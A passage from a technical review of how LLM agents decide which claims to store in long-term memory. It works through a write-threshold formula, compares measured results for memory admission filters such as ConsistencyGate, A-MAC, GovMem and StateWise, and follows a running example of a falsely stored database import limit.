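The right-hand side is the write threshold. Let b = 1, N = 20, h = 5, n₁ = 8, n₂ = 12 and K = 2.

| Retraction | r | C | Write threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works perfectly | 0 | 42 | 0.68 |
| Leaves two fifths of the influence | 0.4 | 66 | 0.77 |
| Does nothing | 1 | 102 | 0.84 |

An agent that is 75% sure of a claim should write it down if retracting the claim later would remove all of its influence, but not if 40% of that influence would remain.

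Surviving influence matters more when someone catches errors early. If the retraction comes after one use instead of eight, the threshold with perfect retraction is only 0.26, so the agent could reasonably store claims that are probably false. At r = 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.69.

The harm h matters at least as much, but few studies measure it. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) come close in *StateWise*, where they gave a coding agent 150 tasks under three conditions, with a key record in its memory correct, removed or wrong. Unsafe actions included overwriting a protected branch.

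| Key record | Tasks done correctly and safely (%) | Tasks with an unsafe action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7 | 0.0 |
| Removed | 45.3 | 9.3 |
| Wrong | 38.7 | 42.7 |

If only successful tasks count, the correct record gained 35.4 points over no record and the wrong one lost 6.6. That makes h about a fifth of b, and the threshold at r = 0.4 falls to 0.18. If each unsafe action also counts as much as ten failed tasks, h is about 2.7 times b and the threshold is 0.64. How sure the agent should be therefore depends a great deal on the damage it could do.

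Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, asked three models questions that required a stored fact. Distorting the fact raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing it raised the rate by 93 to 99.5 points. By this measure, a false entry was no worse than a missing one. A false entry is worse when the agent would otherwise have looked the fact up, or when a wrong action does more harm than an unanswered question.

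### What the formula leaves out

A false entry can lead to derived entries that a retraction doesn't reach. Suppose every entry leads to one derived entry with the same number of uses, and nobody retracts the derived one. At r = 0.4, the loss from a false original is now 166 and the gain from a true one is 40, so the threshold rises from 0.77 to 0.81. More derived entries cannot push it above 0.83, because true entries lead to useful derived entries as well. But true entries can also lead to false ones, as when an agent turned ten sound test repairs into a bad rule, and that would push the threshold higher.

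The formula also covers only writing the claim down or dropping it, but the agent could often test the claim first. If a test settles the question at cost c, it beats writing the claim untested when c is below (1 − p)C, and it beats dropping the claim when c is below pbN. At p = 0.8 and r = 0.4, a test is worth up to 13 units for a single entry and up to 96 for an entry that five derived entries will depend on. A claim that many others will depend on therefore needs only a slightly higher threshold, but it justifies much more testing. Loading one 60 MB file in a single piece the next morning would have been enough to test the import limit.

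The hardest quantity to supply is p, because an agent has only its own estimate of it. Suppose the agent assigns 90% confidence to claims that are true 70% of the time. At r = 0.4, it would calculate an average gain of 11.4 units per entry but lose 5.8.

Evidence on how well models judge their own claims is mixed. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (Owolabi, Gupta and Wang, 2026) studied a Meta system that builds a memory from a user's existing content. The sources supported about 59% of the system's lowest-confidence claims about users' values and about 90% of its highest-confidence ones. But *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) compared seven ways of choosing entries on synthetic data, and a confidence-like score did worst, as 73% of the entries it admitted were false. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes arithmetic problems on which misleading memories led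 an agent to wrong answers, and the agent was more confident in those answers than in its correct ones.

### Two filters

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proposes a filter that checks whether the source supports a claim. When the agent extracts a candidate entry from a conversation or document, the filter gives a model the candidate and the source. The model rates the support five times, from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported), and the filter admits the candidate if the average is at least 0.7.

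For developers who can't tune the threshold, Zhang and Li offer one that rises as the memory fills:

threshold = 0.4 + 0.4 × (share of memory in use).

On synthetic data with the model Qwen2.5-32B, 5.9% of admitted entries were wrong under this rule, compared with 1.2% under the fixed threshold. The store was too large for any run to fill, so the rising threshold never reached its maximum. The rule also seems backwards, because it is most lenient when the store is nearly empty, while Chen and colleagues found that corrections worked best early in a store's life, before errors could spread.

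Half the candidates in each test of ConsistencyGate were wrong. With Qwen2.5-32B, the filter admitted every sound entry and about 1% of the wrong ones on short synthetic texts. On long real conversations, it admitted 58% of the sound entries and 30% of the wrong ones. On shorter real chats in which people stated facts about themselves, it admitted 93% of the sound entries and 54% of the wrong ones. The two tests on real conversations used only 50 and 41 pairs of candidates, respectively.

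The filter rejected 42% of the sound entries from long conversations, mainly because it looks for explicit support and people often imply facts or spread them over many turns. The test was also easier than real use in one way, because Zhang and Li had already placed the correct facts in memory, where the filter could look for support.

A-MAC, the check that Zhang and colleagues propose in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, mostly assesses whether an entry will be useful. It gives each candidate five scores between 0 and 1, adds them using weights learned from labelled conversations, and admits the candidate if the total passes a learned threshold. The last column shows how much A-MAC's F1 for identifying entries worth keeping fell when each score was removed.

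| Score | What raises it | Loss of F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | A model expects the entry to help in future conversations | 0.023 |
| Confidence | The entry's wording matches an earlier turn | 0.015 |
| Novelty | No similar entry is in the store | 0.028 |
| Recency | Someone mentioned it recently (the score halves about every 69 hours) | 0.013 |
| Type | It is a lasting fact, such as a preference, and not a passing state | 0.107 |

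On 225 test candidates, A-MAC admitted 97.2% of the entries worth keeping, but only 41.7% of the entries it admitted were worth keeping, compared with 37.1% for the best existing system tested. The labels record whether an entry was worth keeping, not whether it was true, so these figures don't measure how many false entries A-MAC admitted. When a candidate conflicts with a similar stored entry, A-MAC keeps the higher-scoring version, which may not be the true one.

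### Errors that pass both filters

The claim about the import limit would probably pass both filters. A-MAC would rate it as useful, new, recent and lasting, and its wording would match the agent's own earlier messages. ConsistencyGate would show the model a log in which a 48 MB file loaded and an 80 MB file failed. A model that had already attributed the failure to file size would probably rate the claim as well supported all five times.

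Averaging several checks reduces random errors but not shared ones. If five checks are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong about 6% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. In Zhang and Li's tests, using ten ratings instead of one improved precision by at most two percentage points, which suggests that most of the remaining errors were repeated across ratings. They acknowledge that their filter may repeatedly approve a plausible but false claim when the source alone can't settle it. Using a different model as the checker would help only where the two models make different mistakes.

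Liu and Zhao tested filters on 391 real memory entries, 78 of which the earlier conversation did not support. Depending on the model and the method, the filters admitted 59% to 90% of the unsupported entries. In one case, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends. The entry described her as already building the academy with their support, a connection that was not in the conversation. The import limit has the same fault, since it joins two accurate observations with a cause that neither establishes.

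Invalid combinations of facts are hard to catch when the evidence is scattered. In a controlled test where supporting facts came from several parts of a conversation, a Qwen model detected only 9% of them when it judged each entry as a whole. Checking each required fact and relation raised this to 11%.

More checking can also make a filter refuse good entries. Liu and Zhao asked models to verify four additional details, all true, before admitting valid entries. Gemma's admission rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed.

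### What a filter does over time

A filter improves a store twice, by blocking wrong entries and by leaving fewer of them for the agent to copy. In the earlier model of copying, when a share w of the store is wrong, the wrong share of new candidates is

q = 0.1(1 − w) + 0.6w.

Without a filter, w settles at 20%. Now suppose a filter admits a share s of sound candidates and a share e of wrong ones. The next generation of entries has a wrong share of

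w′ = eq / (eq + s(1 − q)).

With s = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the share of the store that is wrong, w, settles at about 3%. If 20% of the candidates had still been wrong, the same filter would have left 5% of the store wrong. The further drop from 5% to about 3% comes from having fewer errors to copy.

The table applies the same calculation to measured admission rates. The last two columns show the value of 100 candidates, 20 of them wrong, using the write threshold's losses and gains with r = 0.4. The share of unsupported entries in Liu and Zhao's sample was also 20%.

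| Filter | Wrong entries admitted (%) | Sound entries admitted (%) | Long-run wrong share (%) | Net benefit if h = 5 | Net benefit if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 20 | 280 | 1,304 |
| Hypothetical | 20 | 90 | 3 | 1,176 | 1,381 |
| ConsistencyGate, long conversations | 30 | 58 | 8 | 532 | 839 |
| ConsistencyGate, short chats | 54 | 93 | 9 | 775 | 1,324 |
| Liu and Zhao, Gemma with the most detailed check | 59 | 94 | 10 | 724 | 1,328 |
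| Liu and Zhao, Llama with more history | 90 | 97 | 18 | 374 | 1,293 |

Every filter is worth having when errors do a lot of harm. When h = 1, using ConsistencyGate on long conversations is much worse than using no filter, because it loses more value by refusing sound entries than it saves by stopping errors. Of the filters measured, the one with the cleanest store is therefore not the most valuable in either column.

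These figures are based on the assumption that every error is equally easy to catch, which is probably too optimistic. ConsistencyGate searches memory for support, so a false entry already in the store could help copies of itself pass the check. If the hypothetical filter admitted 80% of the errors that follow a wrong entry and 20% of other errors, the long-run share of wrong entries would be about 5% instead of 3%. Real stores may also drift towards being mostly right or mostly wrong, as they did in Chen and colleagues' experiments. In that case, a filter would mainly change the odds of each outcome.

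### What strictness loses

Raising a filter's threshold does not always make the store better. Zhang and colleagues varied A-MAC's threshold and recorded how many useful entries survived.

| Threshold | Candidates admitted | Useful entries admitted (%) | Admitted entries that were useful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100 | 100.0 | 36.0 |
| 0.55 | 83 | 94.4 | 41.0 |
| 0.60 | 76 | 83.3 | 39.5 |
| 0.70 | 42 | 44.4 | 38.1 |

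Moving the threshold from 0.55 to 0.70 threw away more than half of the useful entries, and the quality of what remained fell slightly.

Failing to record a correct memory can do as much harm as recording a wrong one. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues ran 32 sequences of four coding tasks, clearing everything except the memory store between tasks. With a correct memory, the agent completed 91.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely. With a wrong memory it completed 1.0%, and with no memory it completed none.

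Developers may also find it harder to notice true entries that were blocked than false ones that were stored. A false entry can cause a visible failure that someone traces back to memory. When a filter blocks a true entry, the agent repeats work or asks a question again, and nobody sees what it would have known. A developer who adjusts the filter only after visible failures will tend to make it too strict.

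How much a filter helps also depends on the memory store. Xiong and colleagues' language-model reviewer helped one agent and harmed another. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that when many distractors were added to the store, only selective rules reliably beat having no memory.

### Different bars for different entries

A single confidence threshold works badly if confidence means different things for different kinds of claim. Owolabi and colleagues checked 4,715 candidate entries about 100 invented users. For most kinds of claim, the sources supported 96.2% of entries, but they supported only 77.9% of entries about what a user values or believes. Entries about values and beliefs often went beyond the evidence, since someone who enjoys an activity does not necessarily hold a principle about it.

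The researchers then compared a bar for all entries with a bar for value claims alone. Both kept about 80% of the candidates.

| Rule | Admitted entries with support (%) | Important source facts kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Write everything | 92.2 | 85.3 |
| One bar for all entries | 93.8 | 70.3 |
| A bar for value claims only | 96.0 | 83.3 |

The single threshold reduced coverage by an estimated 15 points and the targeted one by an estimated 2. The exact threshold would also depend on which model judged the claims. On a subset of the same value claims, one model found support for 84% and another for 62%. Owolabi and colleagues measured whether the source supported an entry, so they would have counted a faithful copy of a false source as a success.

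How sure an agent should be before writing down a claim can also depend on the claim's source. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that an agent should treat its own first-hand observation differently from a claim by an untrusted agent. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, tested a filter that relied mostly on the source's reputation. With 10 correct facts and 40 false or outdated ones, the filter raised a model's accuracy from 13% to 100%. But all the correct facts came from reputable sources and all the others from disreputable ones, so reputation was nearly enough to tell them apart. On Wikipedia facts, the filter raised accuracy from 85.2% to 98.1%, and a version without source information still reached 96.4%.

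Checking a source's reputation would not have kept the import limit out of memory, because the agent had made the observations itself. Separating what the agent observed from what it concluded, and requiring stronger evidence for the conclusions, would help more.

### Storing observations instead of conclusions

The agent could have written "an 80 MB import failed with the message 'import rejected', and a 48 MB import loaded the day before". It could have been almost certain of that, so the entry would have met any reasonable threshold. The entry would still have been true after the engineer's later discovery about the credential.

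In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents learned a game by writing notes to themselves, and some did worse after 30 hours than at the start. The study suggests that false beliefs in the notes caused this. For example, one agent had written that it must throw towers into position, when it could have placed them.

Raw records also did better than rules in Wang and colleagues' comparison of memory designs. Across nine combinations of task and model, agents succeeded on an average of 53.5% of tasks with records of past work, 49.0% with rules drawn from them and 49.3% with both. Agents that wrote temporary rules and then discarded them did best, at 59.9%.

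Stored observations take longer to read than a stored conclusion, and the agent has to draw its conclusion again each time. It may well repeat the original mistake, but each time it can use whatever it has learned since, while a stored conclusion stays fixed until someone changes it.

### Keeping claims provisional

An agent can also store a claim without yet treating it as established. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps new information in a record of particular events until it passes a further check that it is useful and trustworthy enough for long-term memory. The system also tags recalled information, so that rereading an old entry does not count as new evidence for it. Zahn and Chana's filter archives the entries it refuses, and the system can promote them later.

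A result supports a belief only if that result would be less likely if the belief were false. Suppose the agent is 70% sure of the import limit, then loads a 60 MB file whole, and the import fails. If the limit is real, this was certain to happen. If there is no limit, suppose other faults would cause a failure one time in five. The odds that the limit is real rise from 7:3 to 35:3, a probability of 92%. Thirty successful split imports would leave the probability at 70%, because they are equally likely with or without the limit.

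To address this problem, Qi and colleagues built GovMem, a filter that groups observations sharing a source, prompt or tool before counting them as support. It also looks for counterevidence, then promotes the candidate entry, rejects it or sends it to a person. They tested GovMem on 120 candidates from real agent records against a simpler filter that checked only the number of sources and whether the claim applied to the situation. Of the entries the simpler filter promoted, 37.1% were unsafe to store, compared with 3.2% for GovMem.

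But GovMem sent 69% of candidates to a person and automatically promoted only 45% of the good ones. A much simpler rule, which sent every candidate without independent support to review, had almost the same error rate. It promoted 88% of the good candidates and sent only 49% of all candidates to review. Qi and colleagues also had people examine 133 candidates from other coding agents. These candidates were chosen because they could have a large effect, and the reviewers found none of them safe to promote automatically.

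The word "provisional" also has to survive later rewriting. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) includes instructions for a memory system to keep caveats on uncertain or reported information, but such caveats are easily lost in rewriting. Liu and Zhao followed entries as models repeatedly rewrote them, and counted changes in whether an event was planned, uncertain or real. These changes affected 16% of entries at first and 78% by the fourth round with Gemma, and rose from 12% to 93% with Qwen. The set of entries also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. Keeping the status in a separate field that only a program can change would be safer, much as Tether hides its links from the agent.

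Labels help only if they distinguish true records from false ones. The marks Chen and colleagues added to records in their self-written stores did not, so they made no difference. Confirmed entries should also become harder to overturn without becoming permanent. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) tests whether a well-supported fact resists weak challenges but gives way to strong evidence.

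### Linking entries to their evidence

An agent can be less strict about what it writes down if it links each conclusion to the record behind it, because it can then check the conclusion later. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) describes such a system, WikiTrace. It keeps the full record of each past task, a summary of why the task succeeded or failed, and up to three lessons linked to both. On a new task, the agent sees all the lessons. It is told to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed task, and whenever an action fails.

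Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links as well. Lee and colleagues also measured how often the agent failed tasks that it normally solved without memory. It failed 6.5% of them with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links as well. Rerunning the agent without memory gave a failure rate of 9.7%, so much of what looks like harm from memory is ordinary variation between runs.

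The links seem to help by exposing bad lessons. On tasks the agent had solved three times without memory, a model acting as judge attributed 26 failures to a wrong or misapplied lesson when the agent had lessons alone, and 13 when it also had links. In the simulated text worlds, opening a source led the agent to change its plan 43% of the time. The system cost 17% more per task than the lessons alone.

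For the import limit, the link would lead to a log containing the error "import rejected" and nothing about size. A careful reader could see that the agent had guessed the cause. But Lee and colleagues built their memory once, from tasks the agent had done without memory, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the evidence comes from work done under a false rule. The thirty logs of split imports would look like support for the limit. The whole set of lessons also had to fit in the agent's first message, and a large store would not fit.

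*MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined 115 coding failures in which memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision, and found that agents tended to follow a remembered solution without reassessing it. *TRACE* found in its tests that checking old entries when an agent returns to them adds little if the store already records explicit replacements.

Peng and colleagues told their agent to inspect the current workspace before acting on a wrong record. It did so in 105 of 150 tasks, but got only 42.0% right overall. Their system, StateWise, reached 88.7% by requiring the check. It removes or changes one record at a time to see whether the agent's plan changes. If the plan changes, the system checks that record against the workspace or asks the developer, and saves any correction for later tasks. This limits checking to records that affect a decision, but developers first have to specify how to verify each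 kind of record. To catch the import limit, someone would have had to tell the system where to look up the database's real limits.
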